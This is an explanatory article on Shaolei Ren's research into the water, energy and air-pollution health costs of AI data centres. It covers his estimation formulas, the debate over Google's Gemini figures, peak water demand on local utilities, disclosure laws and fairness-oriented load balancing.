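# Shaolei Ren's case for disclosure and governance of AI's environmental costs

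## Who Shaolei Ren is and how he estimates AI's water use

Shaolei Ren is an engineer and associate professor at the University of California, Riverside. He studies data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI models run, and the local resources they use. Since 2023 he has argued that AI companies should publish how much water and energy their models use. He has since extended the argument to air pollution and its health costs, and to the strain on local water systems. This work began with an estimate of how much water a chatbot uses. Outsiders can make only a rough estimate because only the companies have one of the necessary figures.

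According to his website, Ren earned a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2012, took his first post at Florida International University and moved to the University of California, Riverside, in 2015. He worked on wireless systems and economic theory before he turned to data centres, according to Danelski's profile for the university, *The Unquenchable Thirst of AI*. In 2012 he searched for academic research on the water that computers need and found none. A year later he presented his first paper on the subject, which showed how a company with several data centres could save water by shifting work between them. Most researchers in the field were then looking at carbon.

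Ren's work drew wider attention in 2023 with the preprint *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), on which he is the corresponding author. It applied the method to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model whose successors powered ChatGPT. The Markup interviewed him that April for *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), and in July it published *AI Environmental Equity* (2023), on his finding that AI's environmental costs fall much more heavily on some regions than on others. In November he set out the case for a general audience in *How much water does AI consume?*, a post for OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* in June 2025, after more than two years of review. By then Ren had spoken at TED AI in Vienna and on United Nations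 panels, and had written an article on AI's water use with Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft. He also sits on the steering committee of a water security project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### Why servers need water

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which the data centre removes in two steps. First, air or a closed loop of liquid carries the heat away from the servers, and nothing evaporates. Then the building releases the heat outdoors, and this step consumes water. A company can therefore advertise a closed loop that recirculates the same water and still need much more for the second step. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Ren's group, describes one such site, which has secured 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) of water a day for the hottest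 part of the year.

Many data centres use a cooling tower for the second step. Some of the warm water evaporates in the tower, carrying heat away, and the rest recirculates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so after three to ten cycles the operator drains it and adds clean water, often drinking water. Other sites cool with outside air and use water only when the air is hotter than about 29°C or too dry. Dry coolers use no water on site, but they need more electricity. According to company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected, water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35 per cent less electricity than air-cooled ones.

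Generating that extra electricity also uses water. Coal, gas and nuclear plants drive turbines with steam, then condense the steam with cold water, usually from a river or lake. Most of this water goes back somewhat warmer, and some evaporates. *Water withdrawal* is water taken from a source, whether or not it is later returned. *Water consumption* is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. A cooling tower at a data centre consumes roughly 80 per cent of what it withdraws. Li and colleagues estimate that generating an average kilowatt-hour of US electricity withdraws 43.8 litres and consumes only 3.1.

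Confusing water withdrawal with water consumption can cause an error of a factor of ten or more, and even careful writers do it. Hao (2025), who wrote a book on AI, had to publish a correction because she had said AI could "consume" a volume of fresh water that was actually a projected withdrawal.

Ren's group also sorts water by scope, a scheme taken from carbon accounting. Scope 1 is the water a data centre uses on site, scope 2 is the water used to generate its electricity, and scope 3 is the water used in its supply chain, especially in chip making. The estimate for GPT-3 leaves out scope 3 because public data is lacking. The available figures differ. Apple attributes 99 per cent of its water footprint to its supply chain, whereas Pinheiro Privette, in *AI and Water*, cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that chip making accounts for about 8 per cent of data centres' water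 consumption.

Scope 2 is usually much larger than scope 1. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the direct water consumption of US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, compared with an estimated 211 billion gallons for the electricity they used in 2023. However, data centres mostly use treated drinking water from public systems, while power plants mostly use water that isn't drinkable without treatment. The scope 2 figure also includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which Masley estimates in *I might have found the specific way* to be about half of the US total.

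### The formula and the GPT-3 example

Ren's method needs three ratios besides the energy that the servers use. *Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the litres of water consumed on site for each kilowatt-hour used by the servers. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.17 means another 0.17 kWh for cooling and other overheads on top of each kilowatt-hour of computing. *Electricity water intensity* is the litres of water consumed to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The formula is then:

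water = server energy × on-site WUE + server energy × PUE × electricity water intensity

PUE appears only in the second term because WUE already measures water per kilowatt-hour of server energy, while the power plant has to supply the whole building, including fans and pumps. The paper's full formula adds up water use over successive time periods, because on-site WUE rises in hot weather and the water intensity of electricity changes with the mix of power plants on the grid. Yearly averages are enough for a rough estimate.

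For GPT-3 the authors imagined a medium-sized request, with up to 800 words going in and 150 to 300 coming out. They assumed 0.004 kWh of server energy and used averages for Microsoft's US data centres, where OpenAI ran the model:

- On site: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 0.0022 L, or 2.2 mL
- Off site: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.14 L/kWh = 0.0147 L, or 14.7 mL

The total is 16.9 mL, a little over a tablespoon, so about 30 such requests use half a litre. Only about 65 mL of that evaporates at the data centre.

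The paper's best-known estimate, that GPT-3 consumes a 500 mL bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 responses, comes from repeating the calculation for other Microsoft locations. In Washington State, which gets most of its electricity from dams, a request uses 47.5 mL of water, so ten or eleven requests use a full bottle. In Ireland, a request uses 7.1 mL, so it takes about seventy. The energy per request is the same 0.004 kWh everywhere, so the differences come entirely from climate, cooling and the local grid. In *How much water does AI consume?*, Ren expressed the same range as 1.8 to 12 litres per kilowatt-hour of server energy.

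### Training and the projection for 2027

The same arithmetic gives the water used to train a model. An earlier estimate put the energy for training GPT-3 at 1,287 MWh. At 0.55 L/kWh, that would have evaporated about 700,000 litres on site, and power plants would have consumed another 4.7 million. OpenAI has not disclosed where the training took place, and the on-site figure depends heavily on location. It falls to 180,000 litres with Microsoft's numbers for Iowa and rises to 2.1 million with those for Arizona. This remains a fair estimate for one model from 2020, but an estimate for current models would need their own energy figures.

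Li and colleagues based their 2027 projection on an outside forecast, derived from shipments of AI chips, that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh of electricity worldwide that year. They added a tenth for overheads and multiplied by the US average withdrawal of 43.8 L/kWh, which gave 4.1 to 6.5 billion cubic metres withdrawn at power plants. On-site cooling added less than 0.2 billion. The total, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, is four to six times what Denmark withdraws in a year, or about half of what the United Kingdom does. Projected consumption, meaning the water used up, is 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about an eleventh of the withdrawal.

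The projection's target year has not yet come, but later totals allow a check. Pinheiro Privette reports IEA estimates that all data centres together withdraw more than 9 billion cubic metres of water a year and consume 0.56 billion, with AI taking about 15 per cent of their electricity. If AI's share of the water matches its share of the electricity, its withdrawals would have to grow three- to fivefold to reach the projected range. That growth would be steep but is possible, because the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects AI servers in the United States alone to use 150 to 300 TWh in 2028, more than the worldwide figure on which the projection is based.

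### What outsiders can find and what they cannot

The inputs to the GPT-3 example are of very uneven quality.

| Input | Value used | Origin | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site WUE | 0.55 L/kWh | Microsoft's US average | Yes, where a company publishes it, usually as a yearly average |
| PUE | 1.17 | Microsoft's US average | Yes, on the same terms |
| Electricity water intensity | 3.14 L/kWh | World Resources Institute, 2020 | Yes, though sources differ (Lawrence Berkeley has 4.35) |
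| Place and time of the request | US average | Assumption | No |
| Server energy per request | 0.004 kWh | Assumption, from a remark in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 | No, unless the company discloses it |

WUE and PUE are reasonably well established for the largest companies. Han and colleagues gathered 2024 figures for five of them, filling some gaps with outside estimates, and found PUEs of 1.08 to 1.16 and WUEs of 0.10 to 1.36 L/kWh. The figures for smaller operators are harder to determine. Ren said in a November 2025 talk that many data centres do not have a water meter, according to CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*.

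Server energy is by far the weakest input, and both terms of the formula scale with it. OpenAI's researchers had written that GPT-3 used on the order of 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, without explaining what the figure covered. Li and colleagues treated one page as one response, which gave about 0.004 kWh per response. They argued that this was probably too low, since published tests of the open models Llama-3-70B and Falcon-180B had measured 0.010 and 0.016 kWh per request.

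Later evidence points to lower figures. The Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), which Luers co-wrote, simulated large models on servers that handle many requests at once, as commercial services do. It estimated a median of 0.31 Wh (0.00031 kWh) per ordinary query, including overheads, and concluded that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's own instruments and measured 0.24 Wh and 0.26 mL of water for the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's assistant. The water figure covers only on-site cooling, so it should be compared with Ren's 2.2 mL, not his 16.9 mL.

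With 0.31 Wh and the paper's own water factors, Ren's formula gives about 1.1 mL for an ordinary query, a fifteenth of the GPT-3 result. The "10 to 50 requests" line is therefore out of date for everyday chatbot use. *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, a later post on OECD.AI, still gives the 16.9 mL figure but adds that newer models probably use less. Ren also told Nautilus, in *How Much of a Problem Is AI's Water Use?*, that his separate 2024 estimate of half a litre for a short email written with GPT-4 is outdated. The formula has held up well, but the energy figure that outsiders had to put into it was a problem.

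The gap has nearly closed for short text queries, where Microsoft's simulation and Google's measurement nearly agree. But Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 3.91 Wh for long reasoning queries, in which a model writes thousands of words of intermediate work before it answers. By Ren's formula, that is about 14 mL of water, close to the GPT-3 figure. Oviedo's team also calculated that a service with a billion queries a day needs 0.7 GWh if all are ordinary and 1.7 GWh if one in ten is long. A median such as Google's barely reflects those long queries. Estimates also depend on what they count. The same Gemini prompt comes to 0.24 Wh, or 0.10 Wh if idle machines, building overheads and some other things are left out.

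The case for disclosure rests on missing data. An outsider can look up the water factors and can now make a decent guess at the energy used for a short answer. But a company's total water use also depends on how its traffic divides between short and long answers and which data centres handle it, and no public source reports either.

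## What Ren asks AI companies to publish

Ren's requests have changed as he has moved from AI models to the towns that supply data centres with water:

- **Autumn 2023:** water figures in model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their AI models.
- **August 2024 and early 2025:** more openness about energy and water use, including figures that chatbot users can see.
- **August 2025:** fuller figures for each request than Google had just published for Gemini.
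- **March 2026:** each data centre's water use on its busiest day.

He made the first request in *Water Is the New CO2*, a 2023 magazine article for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, and developed it in *How much water does AI consume?* that November.

### The argument for water in model cards

In the OECD.AI post, Ren argues that fresh water is scarce and shared, that model cards report carbon but not water, that water use is simple to calculate, and that nobody can reduce what they don't measure.

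Ren cited population growth, drought and ageing pipes as reasons for water scarcity. Google's on-site water consumption had risen by 20 per cent from 2021 to 2022 and Microsoft's by 34 per cent, partly because of AI. He conceded that AI had not yet "tangibly taken away" essential water resources, but he worried about how developers would respond to a shared shortage. His premise is sound, but scarcity is local, so a litre evaporated in Arizona matters more than one evaporated in Ireland. This supports publishing water use for each site, whereas a model card would normally give one total for a model that may run in many places.

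Ren compared a model card that omits water use to a food label that omits calories. In an early 2025 interview with Angwin, the founder of the news site Proof News, he explained why water reporting lags behind carbon reporting. Technology companies took up carbon neutrality around 2010 but turned to water only around 2020. Data centres emit almost no carbon on site, so a carbon report has to include emissions from the electricity they use, but most companies' water reports cover only on-site use and omit the water used by power plants. Carbon is a weaker precedent than the food label comparison suggests, though, since Ren also told Angwin that AI products don't show users carbon or energy figures either.

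The claim that the calculation is simple is true for a company with its own meters, which can put its readings into Ren's formula. But at an event held by the OECD and the engineering association IEEE in February 2025, the moderator of the water session called the calculations complex and said they lacked common metrics. According to *The hidden cost of AI*, a summary of the event, one speaker said estimates of water use based on energy use can be off by up to 500 per cent.

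The arithmetic is easy, but companies have to agree on what to count. Between June and August 2025, three companies published figures for the water used by a chatbot request. Elsworth and colleagues list 0.3 mL from OpenAI's chief executive, who did not explain what it covered, and 45 mL from the French company Mistral, for an answer of about 400 tokens (word fragments). Google's own figure was 0.26 mL. Readers cannot tell from these figures how much of the 170-fold gap between Mistral and Google comes from efficiency and how much from differences in accounting.

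Finally, Ren argues that developers could use the measurements to train models at times and places where cooling needs less water, run smaller models in dry regions, and spread the work so that a few drought-hit areas don't bear most of the burden. But a company could do all of this with private figures, so these uses are not enough to justify publishing them.

### Whether publication changes behaviour

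Ren defended disclosure to Angwin with the example of power usage effectiveness (PUE). About fifteen years earlier, he said, no company disclosed it. Now every company does, and competition over the number has made data centres more efficient.

That is plausible, but operators already had reason to save electricity because it is expensive. Google cut the energy used by a median Gemini request 33-fold in the year to May 2025, before it had published any such figure. Water is cheap, and speakers at the OECD event complained that companies often treat it as free. Saving water saves a company little money, so public pressure could matter more for water than it did for electricity.

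Competition over a single number can also do harm. Han and colleagues cite two data centres in Nevada with the same owner, one of which mostly avoids evaporative cooling and has a PUE 6.4 to 10.2 per cent higher as a result. Companies competing on PUE alone would therefore have a reason to evaporate more water, and they could improve a water-only score by using more electricity, so they would have to publish both figures.

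Who receives the figures also matters. In August 2024 the Los Angeles Times reported that experts wanted companies to tell users how much power and water their queries would consume. Ren called transparency "the first step", according to a summary by the Water Education Foundation. He later told Angwin that flight and route searches already show carbon emissions, and that companies might fear similar figures for AI would hurt their growth. But users can do little with the knowledge that a query took a millilitre of water, and they cannot choose which data centre processes it.

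A water utility can do much more. In 2022 West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa, which supplies a very large data centre, said it would consider further projects only if they could cut peak water use significantly from current levels. This is better evidence that water figures can influence companies than the history of PUE is, because the utility could refuse to supply the companies with water. But the utility didn't need published figures, since it can read its own meters.

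### Google's figure for Gemini

Vahdat and Dean (2025) announced Google's 0.26 mL figure on 21 August 2025 in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*. Google described the amount as about five drops. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reported that the company also wanted more consistent measurement across the industry. Ren criticized Google's disclosure, telling Calma in The Verge's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, "They're just hiding the critical information."

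Ren's main complaint was that Google had left out the water used to generate electricity. Masley estimated the total in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. He multiplied 0.3 Wh per request by a US average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, added Google's on-site figure and got 1.62 mL. With Google's actual 0.24 Wh, the total is about 1.3 mL. Google's figure thus omits roughly four-fifths of the water, though the full amount is still small. Masley also objected to the word "hiding", because Google states plainly in its paper that it counts only water used in data centres.

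Ren had a stronger objection to Google's comparison with his own work. Google called its result "orders of magnitude" lower than earlier estimates, including 50 mL from Ren's paper, but that figure was the top of his range and included water used by power plants. Compared with his on-site average of 2.2 mL, the gap shrinks from almost 200-fold to about eightfold. Masley agreed that Google's comparison was misleading.

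Google also reported the carbon emissions of a request only by the "market-based" method, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. Ren wanted the "location-based" figure as well, which reflects the power plants on the local grid. Elsworth and colleagues give Google's location-based average for 2024, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour compared with 94 by the market-based method, but they don't apply it to a request. Applying it gives about 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide from electricity per request instead of 0.02.

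Ren faulted Google for withholding the number of words or tokens behind its median and for comparing a median with averages. Google's method makes this more serious, because the published "median" is itself one model's average. Google's engineers worked out the average energy per request for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models, and used the figure for the one that handled the middle request. Google's paper gives neither the average over all requests nor the number of requests, so outsiders can't work out how much water Gemini uses in total. It also leaves out training and, as PC Gamer's *They’re just hiding the critical information* pointed out, images and video.

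For Ren, an adequate per-request figure would cover water used on site and at power plants, give carbon emissions by location, and state the request's length and the kind of average used. Google met part of this standard and explained its method in unusual detail. But even a perfect figure for Gemini would not show whether a town could supply a new data centre.

### Peak water use and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*

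In March 2026 Han and colleagues in Ren's group addressed the town's problem in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. They consider only the water that US data centres withdraw for their own use, nearly all of it from public systems. A water utility has to size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand, so it needs to know a user's highest daily use. The ratio of that figure to the user's average daily use is called the *peaking factor*.

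Suppose a data centre averages 0.2 million gallons of water a day, or 73 million gallons a year. With a peaking factor of 6, it needs 1.2 million gallons on its busiest day. In a 2006 federal survey, still the most recent, the average water system serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. That would cover the annual use of four of these data centres, but not the demand of even one on the hottest day. A second data centre that averages 0.5 million gallons a day with a peaking factor of 2.2 uses two and a half times as much water over the year but needs slightly less capacity, 1.1 million gallons a day.

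Operators rarely publish their peaks, so Han and colleagues pieced them together from utility data, planning documents and contracts.

| Site or area | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with cooling towers, Phoenix | At least 2.2 | Monthly data for 2019, adjusted to daily |
| Very large data centre, Iowa | At least 6.5 | Monthly water use, adjusted to daily |
| Data centres served by Prince William Water, Virginia | 10 | Utility data for 2024 |
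| Large AI data centre, Wisconsin | Over 30 | Requested peak and expected average |
| Other users combined | 1.5 to 2.5 | Typical range |

Peak water use is highest relative to the average at sites that cool with outside air and evaporate water only in hot weather. The Wisconsin site is expected to need water for at most 480 hours a year. It would average about 23,000 gallons a day, but 700,000 gallons a day have been requested for its peak. Such a site looks very efficient in an annual report despite its high peak demand.

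To project national demand, Han and colleagues multiplied the forecast energy use of computing equipment by the water consumed per kilowatt-hour, converted that consumption into withdrawal, and applied a peaking factor of 4.5. The water data come from the 2024 reports of five companies that own very large data centres and seven that rent out space in theirs. The first group accounts for about 86 per cent of the computing load in its part of the industry, and the second for about 22 per cent. If water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030, or 227 to 604 million if it falls by 10 per cent a year.

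The cost estimate is based on 17 water projects, which suggest a price of $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day of capacity. Without efficiency gains, the total is $7 billion to $58 billion, which the paper describes as generally on the order of $10 billion. This is the value of the infrastructure rather than a forecast of what anyone will pay, since some of the capacity may already exist.

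The choice of 4.5 matters a great deal because the whole total is multiplied by it. Estimates for Northern Virginia, where many data centres share the same utilities, came to 3.5 to 3.7, and Han and colleagues added a quarter as a planning margin. Without the margin, the main range falls to roughly 560 to 1,160 million gallons a day. They also compare their total with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day, but New York's figure is an average, while theirs adds up peaks that would not all fall on the same day. Average use by data centres would grow by 155 to 323 million gallons a day, a sixth to a third of New York's supply.

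The local cases are stronger evidence than the national total. In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre project asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta may have to wait until 2031 to get the full 8 million gallons a day it has secured for its closed-loop site. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, which had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, a request for 1.2 million reportedly led to an upgrade costing more than $100 million, at the developer's expense. The press reported that the water was for cooling, but the company said it was for fighting fires. Publishing the site's daily peak water use would help settle such a dispute once the site is running.

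Han and colleagues ask companies to report peak withdrawal, consumption and discharge for every site each year. They also propose a peak version of water usage effectiveness, the highest daily value over the year. A utility would still need the peak in gallons, because a ratio doesn't show the size of the site.

Their most ambitious proposal is that data centres become "Water Capacity Neutral", or "Pipe Neutral", by adding as much capacity to the local system as they take. Many technology companies already promise to be "water positive", which means returning more water to nature over a year than they consume. That does nothing for a treatment plant on a hot afternoon. The authors measure the effect on a town with a score:

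score = (capacity added − capacity allocated to the data centre) ÷ capacity available in the town

If a town has 2 million gallons of water a day to spare and a data centre takes 1.2 million without adding any supply, the score is −0.6. If the company adds 1.2 million gallons a day, the score is zero. If the score is below −1, the town cannot meet the data centre's request.

The score has two weaknesses. It cannot be calculated for a town with no surplus, where the problem is worst, and more than half of California's urban water suppliers report no annual surplus. It also depends on figures that companies withhold. For example, Han and colleagues say Amazon's pledge of up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana reverses an otherwise negative score, but they also note that the capacity it will fund is undisclosed, so nobody can check that claim.

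### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies often refuse to disclose their allocated water capacity, citing business confidentiality. The concern has some basis, since anyone who knows a site's water use on a given day and its water use per kilowatt-hour can work out how much computing it does. But rivals can already estimate this from public records. Han and colleagues made a similar estimate for a data centre in Leesburg, Virginia, using its water allocation and the capacity of its diesel generators. At least two of the five largest companies in their sample also publish annual water withdrawals for each site.

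California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a different reason when he vetoed a water reporting bill, AB 93, in 2025. He wrote that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers. The burden would be light for a site that already has a water meter, because the operator would report only the year's total and highest daily reading. Operators without a meter would have to install one, which is an argument for starting with large sites.

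The lack of an agreed method is a much stronger objection to publishing figures for each request than to reporting by site, because a site's water use can be read from a meter without dividing it between models or users. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that the lack of a method may have contributed to the shortage of company data, and an IEEE working group is developing a standard.

Utilities already know their customers' peak demand, but residents and neighbouring towns often do not, although they may share the water source and the cost. This is the best reason to make peak figures public rather than leave them with the utility. In Newton County, upgrades for industrial demand and future growth could raise water rates by 33 per cent over two years unless outside money arrives.

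### What the law requires

In late 2024, no US law required AI companies to disclose their energy or water use, according to O'Neill in *AI Is Everywhere Now*. The federal government does publish monthly water figures for individual power plants, so the public can look up a power plant's water use more easily than that of the data centres it supplies.

California came close to requiring more with AB 93, which would have made data centres report their water use to their supplier but was vetoed. Legislators then introduced two more bills on water use and planning, AB 2619 and AB 2469, which were pending in May 2026. At that time, a patchwork of state, federal and local rules still let operators avoid publishing their actual use, according to a study by the think tank Next10 and researchers at Santa Clara University, described in *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea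 how much* (Becker, 2026). The study also found that new projects were spreading into the dry Central and Imperial Valleys.

In other states, much of what the public knows comes from individual contracts, permits and local records. The figures for Lebanon come from an agreement that the city posted online, and those for the Wisconsin AI site from public records. Some states require large users to pay a fair share of the cost of new water infrastructure, but that requirement does not oblige them to publish anything.

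The European Union requires more. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report their energy and water use every year to a European database. The database shows the public only combined totals, and operators can leave trade secrets out of what they publish themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, but it doesn't have to cover water. Together, the two laws cover much of the information Ren wanted in 2023, but neither requires developers to publish it in a model card or data centres to report their peak daily water use.

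## Health and local costs as a matter for AI regulators

A data centre draws its cooling water from the local town, but much of the air pollution from generating its electricity reaches people in other counties and states. In December 2024, Ren and four colleagues, Yuelin Han, Zhifeng Wu, Pengfei Li and Adam Wierman, estimated the monetary cost of that pollution in a study called *The Unpaid Toll*. They have since revised the study and renamed it *Health-Informed Computing*.

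### From electricity to a health cost

The study covers data centres' backup diesel generators (scope 1) and the power plants that supply their electricity (scope 2). Both release *criteria air pollutants*, common pollutants such as fine particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide that governments regulate because of their health effects.

For power plants, Ren and his co-authors started from data centres' electricity use in each state and assigned data centres the same share of the plants' emissions as their share of the electricity. This "average attribution" is a fair way to divide up existing pollution, but it doesn't show how much pollution a new data centre would add, because the grid would meet the extra demand by running particular plants harder.

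Ren and his co-authors collected air permits for data centres' backup generators in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. The permits allow about 13,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides and 600 tons of fine particles a year. Operators mostly run the generators for maintenance, so the researchers assumed emissions of 10 per cent of the permitted level. They estimated that these emissions would cause 13 to 19 deaths and $220 million to $300 million in health costs a year. The assumption looks slightly high. *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, cites a state report that put actual emissions in 2023 at about 7 per cent of the permitted level.

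Ren and his coauthors then entered the emissions into COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). COBRA first estimates how much the emissions raise pollution in every county, using a simplified model of how pollutants spread. It then uses each county's population and existing rates of illness to estimate the extra asthma symptoms, heart and lung disease, and early deaths. Finally, it assigns each outcome a monetary value and adds these up to get the *health cost*.

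| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (TWh) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Early deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |
| Share of the health cost of all stationary fuel combustion | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Electricity accounts for 92 per cent of the 2023 total, and the health cost equals about 44 per cent of what the data centres paid for that electricity. COBRA's range for 2023 is $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion, which doesn't cover every source of error. The model's background emissions for both years reflect rules in force in May 2018, and the authors warn that later changes could make a substantial difference. The deaths are statistical. Ren told Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, in early 2025 that the pollution contributes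 to deaths across a population, but that nobody can trace a particular death to a data centre.

The last row of the table compares data centres with all the fuel that power plants, factories and buildings burn. By that standard their national burden is small, and the current version of the study calls it modest. An earlier version, which called for "urgent attention", projected about the same $20 billion for 2030 but said it could match or exceed the health cost of road traffic in California. The two comparisons are compatible but leave very different impressions, and the newer one is better for judging national importance.

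Much of the 2023 cost also came from computing unrelated to AI. Ren told Krietzberg that AI made up roughly 20 to 30 per cent of US data centre computing that year, which would put its share of the cost at $1.3 billion to $2 billion. He expected AI to use 70 to 80 per cent of the servers' energy by 2028, so it would account for a much larger share of the projected cost.

### An independent estimate

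Muller (2026), an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, separately estimated the damage from US data centres' electricity use in 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*. He used a database of about 2,800 individual data centres, power plant emissions mostly from 2025, and a different pollution model, AP4. He put the damage from local air pollution at $4.6 billion for 251 TWh of electricity, and that from greenhouse gases at $20 billion.

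Only the first figure is comparable with the study by Ren's group. It works out at 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.5 cents for the power plant part of the group's 2023 estimate. Muller counts only deaths from fine particles, while COBRA also includes illness and deaths from ozone. Muller's emissions data are also newer.

The remaining uncertainty is large. When Muller assumed a stronger link between fine particles and death, his total rose by $6.1 billion, all of which must come from air pollution. That would raise his figure to about 4.3 cents, above the estimate from Ren's group. Both studies put the national cost in the billions of dollars a year, but neither estimate is reliable to within a factor of two.

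Both national estimates could miss a growing source of pollution because some new data centres generate their own power around the clock. The biostatistician Michael Cork describes a study of one such site, the Vantage data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, in Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*. He and his colleagues estimated that its gas turbines cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. Ren's group estimated that all the backup generators in Virginia cause $220 million to $300 million.

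### Where the pollution goes

In 2023, the health cost per household in the worst-hit county was roughly $330, about seven times the national average and about 200 times the cost in the least affected county. Several of the worst-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply electricity to data centres across the state line. The total health cost of pollution from Virginia's generators is nearly four times as high in Montgomery County, Maryland, as in Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centres. Montgomery County is downwind and has more people.

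This geography is the basis for two of the study's recommendations. The first is that companies should add criteria air pollutants and their health effects to the energy reports they already produce, which cover much of the necessary information, such as a site's location, electricity use and fuel use. The second, "attention to all", is that companies and officials should count the people near distant power plants as well as the neighbours of a data centre. A town can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, but people near the power plant may not know that the data centre exists.

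It is less clear whether poorer people bear more of the burden. The earlier version of the study found that the costs fell particularly on low-income communities. Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, looked at overall air quality within a mile of EPA-regulated data centres. They found worse air than the national median, especially in communities of colour, but no significant national link with low income. Their method would miss the West Virginia counties and measures pollution from every source, so their results neither confirm nor refute the earlier finding.

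### Scheduling with health costs in view

The study's third proposal, *health-informed computing*, uses the fact that companies can move some work between data centres. Many already do this to save money or carbon. Ren's group would have the scheduling software compare sites by this sum for each kilowatt-hour:

cost = electricity price + health cost + (carbon price × carbon emissions)

Counting health costs can change which site is best for training an AI model. The study considers a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which takes about 30 GWh to train. Electricity costs 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour at Altoona, Iowa, and 7.5 cents at Prineville, Oregon, so a company that looked only at its bill would choose Iowa. But the health cost per kilowatt-hour is about 8.4 cents in Iowa and 0.8 cents in Oregon. Excluding carbon, the combined cost is 15.3 cents in Iowa and 8.3 cents in Oregon, which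 makes Oregon much the better choice. The whole training run would cause $2.5 million in health costs in Iowa and $0.23 million in Oregon.

The paper also simulates a year of scheduling for a large technology company with 13 data centre locations in the United States. With a carbon price of $50 a ton, health-informed scheduling cut the estimated health cost by about 25 per cent, from $393 million to $294 million. Electricity costs fell by 3 per cent and carbon emissions by 2 per cent. Scheduling for carbon alone cut emissions by 7 per cent but raised health costs by 3 per cent. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is released, while the harm from fine particles depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind.

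The 25 per cent figure is probably close to the best case. The simulation let each data centre run at up to one and a half times its normal energy use, and a company short of AI chips is unlikely to have that much idle capacity. The simulation's health prices also cover only deaths, and the authors call the results illustrative. Choosing a good location before construction avoids the need for spare capacity, and Ren's group recommends considering health costs in that decision too.

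### Environmental inequity as a question of fairness

Scheduling for the lowest total cost can concentrate the burden on one place. Ren had raised the problem of such uneven regional burdens before the health study, calling it *environmental inequity*. Researchers on AI fairness have mostly studied whether a model's predictions disadvantage certain people. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI*, Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that the regional distribution of environmental costs is also a question of fairness. They point out that the UN agency UNESCO recommends against using AI where it has "disproportionate negative impacts on the environment".

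Li and Ren (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, explain the idea with an example of two data centres, one of which uses water twice as efficiently as the other. A company minimising total water use would send all its work to the efficient one. Li and Ren would instead send two-thirds of the work there and one-third to the other.

Suppose there are 300 units of work, and each takes one litre of water at the efficient site and two at the other. Sending all the work to the efficient site uses 300 litres, all from one community. Sending two-thirds there and the rest to the other site uses 200 litres at each. This reduces the worst-hit community's burden by a third but raises total water use by a third, to 400 litres.

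The aim is to reduce the highest regional cost, a rule known as *minimax fairness*. Li and Ren reject equal burdens as a goal in itself, because a company could achieve them by doing more damage in less affected places. In the example, the two sites end up with equal burdens only because this makes the higher burden as low as possible.

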